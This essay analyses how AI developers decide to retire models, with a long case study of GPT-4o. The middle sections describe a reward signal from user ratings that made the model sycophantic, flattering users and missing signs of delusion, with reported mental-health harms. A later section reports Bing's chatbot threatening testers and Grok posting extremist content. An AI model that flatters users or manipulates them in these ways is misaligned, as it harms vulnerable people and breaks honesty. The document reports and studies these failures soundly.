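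Customers who pay more get some extra time, but often not much. When OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise customers could use it for another six days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that enterprise and education customers can also turn on some older models for a limited transition period. A large API customer that pays for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date raises *m*₁ in the formula until keeping the model is worthwhile.

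Google Cloud explicitly ties the retirement of a stable Gemini model to its successor, announcing the retirement date only once the next stable version is public. It blocks new access to the model one month before retirement.

These schedules, like the counts of closed government agencies, do not show how often a team persuaded executives to postpone an announcement. A model kept for six extra months because its product manager argued well would look the same in the table as one kept because it was profitable.

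### Sora

OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, comes closer to a test of internal loyalty, because Sora had no successor and its team wanted to continue. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a newsletter account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI had hoped Sora would become another mass-market success like ChatGPT. OpenAI previewed the model in February 2024 and launched an updated version with its own app in September 2025. The app peaked at around a million daily users shortly after launch and soon had fewer than half that. Each clip took minutes to generate and needed far more computing power than text or images, and Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day.

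The team proposed training a new video model that would work inside ChatGPT. Executives balked at the cost and gave up on video generation altogether. They scheduled app and web access to end on April 26, 2026, and API access to end on September 24. The team was to move to robotics and to world models, which simulate how surroundings change.

Like Intel, OpenAI reportedly moved capacity first, diverting Sora's processors to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud, before it announced the closure. The account does not mention a standing rule like Intel's, so this may have been a one-off decision by executives.

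With a negative *m*₁, the formula can favor closure even when there is no replacement. Sora was losing $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month, and OpenAI had a better use for the processors. But the closure effectively ended a partnership in which Disney planned to invest up to $1 billion. That sum would have covered Sora's losses for nearly three years, although Disney would have received a share of OpenAI in return.

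OpenAI closed Sora even though it had a team with a plan, a famous partner and the company's publicly stated hopes behind it. This is good evidence that internal support can't save a product that loses money and uses scarce chips, but much weaker evidence about profitable products. The team may also have resisted less than it could have, since its members were getting other work. OpenAI didn't close Sora because it was dangerous, so the case is little evidence of how executives weigh harm against revenue.

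### What Anthropic keeps after retirement

Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models, which can look like a concession to people who are attached to them, costs very little to keep. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a model with a trillion weights, for example, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which costs about $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Anthropic calls the promise a small and low-cost first step.

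The main expense is running a model for the public, though people disagree about how much that costs. In the forum discussion under *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter questioned Anthropic's claim that the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models, given that OpenAI had on the order of 100 in its API. Another thought that most of the cost comes from answering millions of users. If that is right, retiring a model saves less than it seems to, because those users will send their requests to another model. The developer saves mainly by no longer holding machines ready for the old one. That reserve plausibly grows with the number of models, as Anthropic says, but it could be small for a model that answers slowly or only on request.

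Claude Opus 3 is the clearest example of affection for a model influencing how it was retired. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat application and, on request, to API customers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives several reasons. Researchers found the model interesting, many users "both inside and outside Anthropic" loved it, and the company wanted to act on preferences the model had expressed in an interview about its retirement. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for its essays.

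A strict margin-per-hour rule would hardly have led to that newsletter, so the economic view is too strong if it means that attachment never matters. But Anthropic limited who could use the model, made no promise to treat other models the same way, and said it could not afford to keep them all. Staff attachment seems to have influenced which old model got a small amount of capacity, while cost still limited how many could be kept.

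### What Anthropic owes and what its customers owe

Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows how much the company depends on outsiders. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported these figures from it:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.28 billion |
| Part of it from enterprise customers who pay by use | $13.1 billion (about 80%) |
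| Cost of serving customers, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure for research and development, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion |
| Future cloud computing purchases | At least $475 billion |
| The same with chip leases | Up to $750 billion |
| Contracted revenue still to come, June 2026 | About $10.8 billion |

Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion no matter how little its customers use its models. Many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had promised to buy at least $44 of cloud computing for each dollar of future revenue it had under contract. This ratio somewhat overstates the danger, because the purchases are spread over years and revenue has been growing quickly, up 1,300% in a year. Anthropic is also trying to move enterprise customers to multiyear contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for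 minimum spending. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, this is an attempt to reduce dependence.

Fixed commitments make it more expensive to withdraw a model that has no replacement. The earlier loss of $2.6 million assumed that the company could stop paying for idle processors. If the company instead charges $5 per processor hour and owes a $3 lease payment whether or not it uses the hour (these prices are also fictitious), its margin is still $2, but each idle hour costs it $3. So *m*₂ is minus $3, and the loss rises to $5.6 million. A planned retirement remains about as attractive as before, because the successor uses the hours.

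Anthropic's revenue is concentrated in usage-based sales to companies, so a sudden loss of trust among business customers is more dangerous to it than the anger of a few thousand subscribers. Whether any single customer could dictate terms would depend on its share of sales.

The supply of computing is concentrated too. Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of the promised purchases, or about 82%. Amazon and Google also sell Claude models through their cloud platforms, and they set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate themselves. Anthropic therefore does not fully control when its models go out of use, even in routine cases.

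Other parts of the filing fit the economic view less well. Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers, although it took in almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving them. Intel's rule would have moved processors from research to customers for as long as customers wanted more, and Anthropic's patchy service in early 2026 suggests that they did want more. Anthropic's executives evidently expect the next models to earn even more. That forecast may be right, but people who believe in a project can influence a forecast much more easily than they can influence last month's margin per wafer.

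Anthropic has also put revenue at risk on purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. According to the filing, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. A resource dependence theorist could explain the refusal by arguing that Anthropic also depends on its researchers, some of whom might have left if it had agreed. But the theory rules out very little if any resource can be picked as the explanation afterward. A fair test would have to specify in advance which supplier matters most.

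### How revenue reaches the people who decide

Critics of the economic view can accept most of this evidence and still reject that view's conclusion about internal loyalties. Revenue affects a decision only if someone in the company measures it, forecasts it and argues from it, and the team that earns the revenue usually does this. Dependence on customers would then affect decisions through internal constituencies.

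In the early 1970s, Pfeffer and Salancik studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois and found that those that brought in more outside grants and contracts had more power within the university. The powerful departments also got more of the scarcest funds than their teaching load would explain. A product team that brings in a large part of an AI company's revenue could gain similar influence, including over matters that revenue is not supposed to decide, such as safety testing.

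Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower described how this works inside companies in a 1996 study of disk drive makers. Engineers at the leading firms often built early versions of the smaller drives that later took over the market. At Seagate, which made drives for desktop computers, marketing managers showed a prototype to their main customers, who wanted more storage rather than a smaller drive. The managers forecast low sales, senior executives withdrew their support, and newer firms took the lead. Seagate's customers influenced the executives through the managers whose job was to serve them, without ordering the company to drop the project.

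An AI company could weigh a retirement in much the same way. In the illustration, retirement gains $0.4 million if *L*, the margin lost on other products, is $0.4 million. If the product team estimates *L* at $0.9 million, the same retirement loses $0.1 million. Nobody can know *L* beforehand because it depends on how many customers would leave, and the team that knows those customers best would also lose the most from the change. At Intel, the belief that the sales staff needed memory chips was in effect a claim that *L* was large, and it turned out to be wrong. The rule worked despite that belief because it left *L* out and finance staff could calculate the margin without asking the memory group.

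Sora cannot settle this dispute because its team had little revenue, so both sides would expect it to lose. A better test would be a profitable model whose successor would earn the company more but count toward another team's targets. If revenue alone decides, retiring the old model should take about as long as it would if one team owned both. If revenue affects the decision through the teams that earn it, the old model should last longer, and its retirement should speed up once executives give both models to the same team.

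A company could also check the forecasts by recording, before each retirement, how much business the product team expects to lose, and comparing that with the actual loss over the next six months. Errors in both directions would suggest honest uncertainty. Regularly predicting much larger losses than occurred would suggest that the teams were using revenue as an argument for keeping models they wanted to keep anyway.

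## GPT-4o from the April 2025 rollback to its retirement

The public record of attempts to remove OpenAI's GPT-4o is fuller than that for any other AI model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to it in April 2025, removed the whole model that August but restored it for paying users within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

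If internal constituencies protect models, GPT-4o should have had strong protection. Dashboards inside OpenAI tracked how much it added to ChatGPT's daily users, and employees heard about the figures at company meetings, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). A person who worked on the model called the increase in use a "wow" bump, according to the same article, reprinted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

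### How user ratings made the model flatter people

OpenAI refines its chat models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes reward agreement too, and the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

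A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer wins only while

3*w* < 2(1 − *w*),

which means while *w* is below 0.4. Raising *w* from 0.35 to 0.45 would reverse what the model learns.

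OpenAI had also changed how the update used memory and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI had already been relying on users' preferences before this update. ChatGPT had been showing people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Schechner and colleagues report that some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

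### The testers' doubts and the launch

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. In early 2023 he had helped the company start regularly measuring how often people used the product, which he says was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about what happened next.

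Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their behavior. Four employees said one candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, which had shaped ChatGPT's tone for years, was in charge of the check. One member told the *Times* that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article implies that this happened before the launch but gives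 no date.

OpenAI gave a milder account a week after the launch. It acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI's denial covers only the hands-on tests, and in the same document the company acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Slack channel could have been part of that discussion without appearing in the test results. A complaint about extravagant praise is also a complaint about tone, so people could honestly disagree about whether a tester had flagged sycophancy. On either account, people at OpenAI had raised the problem before the launch, and the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged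 sycophancy.

The few testers who were concerned had no measurement to support them. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Those in charge therefore had to weigh good A/B results against the testers' impressions. They decided to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

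The launch partly supports the view that companies miss warnings, since a sycophancy test might well have stopped HH. But the warning did reach the people making the decision, who gave it too little weight. The product team tracked how many users returned each day, but there was no measure of sycophancy, and no team had the power to stop a launch over it. This favors the version of the economic view in which revenue affects decisions through the metrics used by the teams that earn it.

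OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Chief executive Sam Altman said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon posted examples of absurd flattery. In one, the chatbot told a user that a soggy cereal café had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to revert. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and the flattery quickly decreased. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

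Escalation of commitment doesn't explain the rollback well, because the people who had approved HH gave it up within three days of its full release, even though Altman had publicly praised it. Structural inertia doesn't either, because the company acted almost as fast as its engineers safely could. But the decision was also easy, because the previous version could run on the same machines, nobody lost service, and the complaints were coming from some of ChatGPT's keenest users.

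### Why the rollback stopped at GG

OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which staff called GG. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, described this as an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH but still sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

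OpenAI's updates combine many small changes in one model, and engineers cannot take out the flattery alone because it is not a separate component. Rolling back an update therefore removes its improvements along with the flattery. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a month, to show how this tradeoff can make it reasonable to remove one sycophantic update and keep another.

| Update | Value of its improvements | Harm from the sycophancy it added | Result of rolling it back |
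|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 2 | 9 | Gain of 7 |
| GG | 10 | 6 | Loss of 4 |

If OpenAI had released GG's better mathematics and its new manner as two separate updates, it could have removed only the new manner and gained the full 6. Because they came together, removing 6 of harm would have meant losing 10 of benefit. The problem gets worse with each earlier update a company undoes, because it loses that update's improvements too.

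The result depends on who estimates the figures. OpenAI could measure improvements in mathematics and coding, but it had no test for sycophancy, and most of the harm fell on users. If the true harm from GG was 12 rather than 6, going back further would have been right. Bundling may also give a faulty version more defenders. An engineer who had improved its coding would have had a reason to oppose the rollback, even if he disliked its manner as much as Model Behavior did. This is a guess, since nobody has published an account of who argued for stopping at GG.

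OpenAI had some reason to suspect that the harm was large. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may also use a chatbot more, but the finding should have made the company warier of treating users' coming back every day as a sign of quality.

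In April 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress. So the company knew that GG was sycophantic but did not know how many people this harmed.

GPT-4o stayed the default for 101 days after the rollback began. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. HH cannot explain every such case, because Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before HH came out.

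That spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy, an internal alert that moves staff onto one problem. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues about work to protect vulnerable users, and several afterward told him about their own families and offered to help. But the main remedy was GPT-5, a new default model that flattered less and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI did not fully fix the fault until it had a successor that kept the improvements. Resource dependence would predict this, though a company concerned only for its users might also have waited for a better model if it believed GG's harm was small.

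### The August removal and its reversal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported that users got no notice period. OpenAI wanted to get rid of ChatGPT's confusing menu of models and have GPT-5 choose how to handle each request.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is strong evidence against the idea that staff protect successful models. GPT-4o had been the default for 15 months and had received more internal praise for growth than any rival on record, yet the company dropped it for everyone in a day. During the GPT-5 launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Product staff had a new model to promote and a menu to simplify, so their interests favored the removal.

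The resistance came from users. By noon in California the next day, Altman had written on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. By August 12 it was available again to all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him saying it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for work. Roytburg (2025) reported that he also said OpenAI had botched the launch.

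Free users of ChatGPT, who were the large majority, never got GPT-4o back, though some of them presumably missed it as much as subscribers did. Restoring the model only for subscribers, who could cancel their payments, fits the view that revenue drives such decisions. A chip shortage would explain the restriction almost as well, because it would also lead a company to limit an extra model to a small group. Altman said GPT-4.5 would be available only on the most expensive individual plan because it needed so many chips.

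When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it already knew that the model had at times failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It had said so publicly days before launching GPT-5. It restored the model for the people who had complained most about losing it, a group that probably included some of those most dependent on it.

### "Code Orange" and the target for daily users

In September, OpenAI began to reduce the harm without removing GPT-4o by passing some sensitive conversations to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Turley confirmed on September 27 that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation. Rerouting largely solved the bundling problem, because a subscriber could keep GPT-4o for fiction or business ideas while a safer model answered when he sounded distressed, provided the system recognized the distress.

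In October, however, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, this time about growth. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the *Times* he had said that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

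The term "code red" is less significant than it sounds, because OpenAI repeatedly uses such declarations to focus staff on one goal, as chief research officer Mark Chen explains in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). The declaration's target is better evidence than its name, because it gave the product organization a measurable reason to make ChatGPT more appealing soon after the company had made it more cautious.

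The memo did not call for keeping GPT-4o. OpenAI later said that complaints about losing GPT-4o led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let users choose a friendlier style. If a successor could be just as likable, the product team could reach its target without the old model. By January, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, so keeping it would hardly have affected the 5% target. This supports the earlier suggestion that product teams are attached to the product line rather than a particular model.

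OpenAI continued to train its models on user signals after replacing GPT-4o, even though this kind of data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In December, Altman told staff in a "code red" memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has since limited how much influence those signals have in training, and by its own measure an October update to GPT-5 cut unsuitable responses about mental health by 65%. Even so, the people who favored training on user preferences evidently still had influence at the company.

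### Why OpenAI retired it in February 2026

At a public question session in late October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but that paying adults would keep access for the time being. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, which barely counts as "plenty". OpenAI said it was retiring the model because its newer models now had the qualities people had missed and because almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, but it did not mention harm in the announcement.

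The risk of harm was another reason for the retirement, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had told colleagues in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers credited their suits with forcing the retirement. OpenAI had a clear legal reason not to cite harm publicly, because the plaintiffs could have quoted the statement.

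The two reasons are compatible, since low use made GPT-4o easier to retire and the risk of harm gave OpenAI a motive to retire it. But OpenAI was partly responsible for the low use. Only people paying at least $20 a month could choose GPT-4o, they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, and ChatGPT could still switch them to another model when they became emotional.

The 0.1% can also stand for very different numbers of people, because OpenAI did not explain which total it had used. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. The *Journal* wrote that it could mean hundreds of thousands. Applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it comes to 800,000. The share among people who could choose GPT-4o must have been higher. If one user in 20 paid,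 for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who paid.

At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers bring in $24 million a year and 800,000 bring in $192 million. Some subscribers paid more, but many would not have canceled. OpenAI could afford the loss, but the number of people affected was significant. OpenAI took an even smaller share of users seriously in its own safety research. After GPT-5's release, Heidecke's team estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

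In this case, the retirement is the strongest evidence for the economic view. OpenAI knew by August at the latest that GPT-4o could harm people, kept it while enough subscribers wanted it, and retired it once few did. A defender could plausibly reply that a slower exit was kinder to people who depended on the model and that rerouting had reduced the danger in the meantime, but then it is odd that the final notice lasted only two weeks.

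### When each group of customers lost access

The model did not disappear for everyone in February. Business customers kept it longer, and some developers who use the API still have it.

| Customers | What they used | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot users | GPT-4o in a coding assistant | August 6, 2025 (as scheduled in June) | 47 days |
| Free ChatGPT users | GPT-4o | August 7, 2025 | None |
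| Individual ChatGPT subscribers | GPT-4o, after its return | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| API customers | chatgpt-4o-latest, the version tuned for chat | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| Business, enterprise and education customers of ChatGPT | GPT-4o inside custom chatbots | April 3, 2026 | About 9 weeks |
| API customers | The May 2024 snapshot | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| API customers | The August and November 2024 snapshots | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

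GitHub, a Microsoft-owned company separate from OpenAI, set the first date, which appears in its *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025). Most of the other dates are in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its help pages. The last date applies to all API customers, not only large enterprises, though some may be able to buy dedicated capacity after it.

The order in which users lost GPT-4o only partly follows revenue. People who paid nothing lost it first, then individual subscribers, then organizations, and finally developers who pay for each use. The exception is chatgpt-4o-latest, whose users also paid for each use but lost it eleven months before other API customers will lose the last two snapshots. VentureBeat attributed that decision to cost, because GPT-5.1 could do more at a similar or lower price, but the same reasoning would have applied to the older snapshots.

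The difference may lie in the versions. The snapshots that lasted longest date from 2024, before GG and HH, while chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI planned in March 2025 to offer the newer version as a dated snapshot but never did. Once chatgpt-4o-latest was gone, no API customer could get the later, more sycophantic GPT-4o through the standard service. That is what one would expect if safety mattered to the decision. However, OpenAI had announced the removal date for chatgpt-4o-latest in November, before it announced the retirement from ChatGPT. Organizations also kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April, although people are less likely to become emotionally attached to a chatbot that handles routine work questions.

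Promises to customers explain some of the dates. OpenAI gave customers almost exactly the notice its policy promises for chatgpt-4o-latest (three months) and the May 2024 snapshot (six months). For the last two snapshots, as for GPT-4.1, it gave three months instead of six. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, so the company evidently did not treat its policy as strictly binding.

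Technical need explains why API customers as a group got more time, since they have to test and rewrite software. It does not explain why free users got no notice while subscribers using the same app got six more months. Revenue best explains that difference, while technical need and OpenAI's published policy explain more of the differences among paying customers.

### What insiders did and what users did

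The clearest resistance inside OpenAI came from Model Behavior, which objected to releasing HH. The clearest decision to keep a faulty version was the choice of GG. In August and February, all the known internal pressure was for removal. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote in a public post, which he later deleted, that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Before the February retirement, staff worked on how to break the news considerately, but no published report describes a team that tried to stop the retirement.

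The #keep4o campaign to keep GPT-4o came from users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them, and Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a protest about rights.

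These posts came from only 381 accounts, and none came from Reddit, where one complaint got 10,000 upvotes. Wu's larger collection contains 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, or about ten posts per account. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about switching to something else. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off.

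Protest posts peaked around the retirement in February, when more than 20,000 people also signed petitions. OpenAI restored the model in August but did not reverse the February retirement, so the volume of protest cannot explain the difference. In August, OpenAI had removed the model for everyone without warning and did not know how many subscribers would leave. By February, it had six months of data on how many users still chose GPT-4o, could offer them warmer successors, and faced a growing number of lawsuits. Some users responded by building their own versions through the API, which weakens any claim that the retirement removed the danger.

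Users also influenced the company in opposite ways. Their ratings helped make the model sycophantic, their complaints ended HH within days, and their protests brought GPT-4o back. Each time, the company was responding to people it wanted to keep as customers. Internal constituencies mattered most in deciding which user reactions counted, because the product team measured whether people came back, while in April nobody measured whether the conversations were good for them.

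The documents that could test this further are still private. The A/B results would show how much HH increased daily use. Messages from the last weekend of April could reveal who wanted to keep GG and whether anyone proposed going back further. Cancellation figures for August 7 and 8 would help show whether Altman was reacting to lost revenue or to the complaints themselves. Some of this may come out in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14, 2026, as well as private suits, and plaintiffs can usually demand internal records. For now, most of what outsiders know about the debates inside OpenAI comes from the company's statements and from employees who spoke to reporters, some with its approval and others anonymously for fear of losing their jobs.

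## Is withdrawal harder when no replacement is ready?

OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o permanently until it had successors that most users accepted. If the lack of a substitute makes removal harder, we would expect companies to withdraw a model more slowly, or only under orders, when they have nothing else to offer its users. Of the four explanations, resource dependence predicts this most directly. If executives are defending their own decision, a substitute should help only a little, because they would still have to admit a mistake.

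Revenue and substitutes have to be considered together. Suppose a model earns a margin of *R* a day, and the company would keep a share *s* of that margin by moving customers to a substitute. Withdrawal then costs

*R*(1 − *s*)

a day. A model that earns $10 million a day costs $0.5 million a day to withdraw if a substitute keeps 95% of the margin. A model that earns only $1 million a day costs twice as much to withdraw if it has no substitute. The more popular model can therefore be the easier one to give up.

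A replacement makes withdrawal easier only if it comes from the same company. A competitor's model may serve customers just as well, but it makes withdrawal more expensive for the developer, because customers who would otherwise have waited can switch to it.

### Tay, Galactica, Bing and Gemini

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The company earned nothing from Tay and had a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, running in China.

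Meta put a demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, online on November 15, 2022. Scientists showed that it wrote convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the demo down on the third day. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained sarcastically to a critic that people could no longer have fun misusing Galactica. So the demo had a powerful defender inside the company, but it earned no money, and researchers could still download the model.

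Microsoft was less willing to give up the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. More than a million people joined the waiting list within 48 hours, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of market share it gained in search advertising would be worth $2 billion in revenue. The chatbot then insulted and threatened some of its testers. On February 16 the *New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot told a reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, and within a week it began to relax the limit.

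Tay and Bing fit the economic view, since Microsoft removed a free experiment and kept a product from which it expected to make a lot of money. But their faults also differed. Bing's chatbot misbehaved mostly in long conversations, so limiting their length removed much of the problem. Tay learned from hostile users, and no comparably simple limit would have fixed that.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini made historical errors in its images, such as drawing racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22, about two days after complaints began to spread. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said the feature should return within a couple of weeks, but it took six months and went to paying subscribers first. Google could probably tolerate the delay because few people used Gemini mainly to draw people, and the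 rest of the product kept working.

The table compares these cases with later ones. Time to act runs from the first widely reported incident unless an entry gives another starting point.

| Case | Time in service | Users or revenue attached | Who decided | Time to act | What remained available | Did access return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | 16 hours | Free experiment | Microsoft | Under a day | XiaoIce, in China | Only briefly, by accident |
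| Galactica demo, 2022 | 3 days | Free experiment | Meta | About 2 days | The downloadable model | No |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | 10 days | Over 1 million people waiting; expected advertising revenue | Microsoft | A few days | The chatbot, with short conversations | Never withdrawn |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | 3 weeks | Small part of a mostly free app | Google | About 2 days | Text and other images | After 6 months |
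| Grok's public replies, July 2025 | About 4 months | Users of X | xAI | 16 hours after a faulty update | Private chat | Within days |
| Grok's editing of photos, January 2026 | About 2 weeks | Free and paying users of X | xAI, under pressure from governments | About 2 weeks | Other image creation, for subscribers | Restricted, not withdrawn |
| Waymo's freeway rides, May 2026 | 6 months | Part of a paid service | Waymo | Within 2 weeks of incidents on May 18 | Rides on city streets | After about 2 months |
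| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Paid flagship open to hundreds of millions | US government | Under 7 hours after the order | Opus 4.8 and older models | After 19 days |
| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | 3½ months since their return | Part of a paid service | California; Waymo elsewhere | 6 days | Rides on city streets | Not by November 18 |

The table leaves out OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, where the previous version took over immediately, and the company's 2026 pauses, which stopped internal work rather than a product.

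None of the companies in the table withdrew its only important product, so these cases cannot show how a company would behave if it had to. They do suggest that companies act quickly when they can remove one feature and keep the rest of the business running.

### When users want the harmful output

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok's public text replies seemed to stop that afternoon, followed by its images. xAI was due to release a new version the next day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the apology, in which xAI blamed an update that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The faulty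 code had been live for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, and people could still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen.

This was close to an ordinary rollback. xAI could take out the faulty code, and hardly any customer would have paid to keep it.

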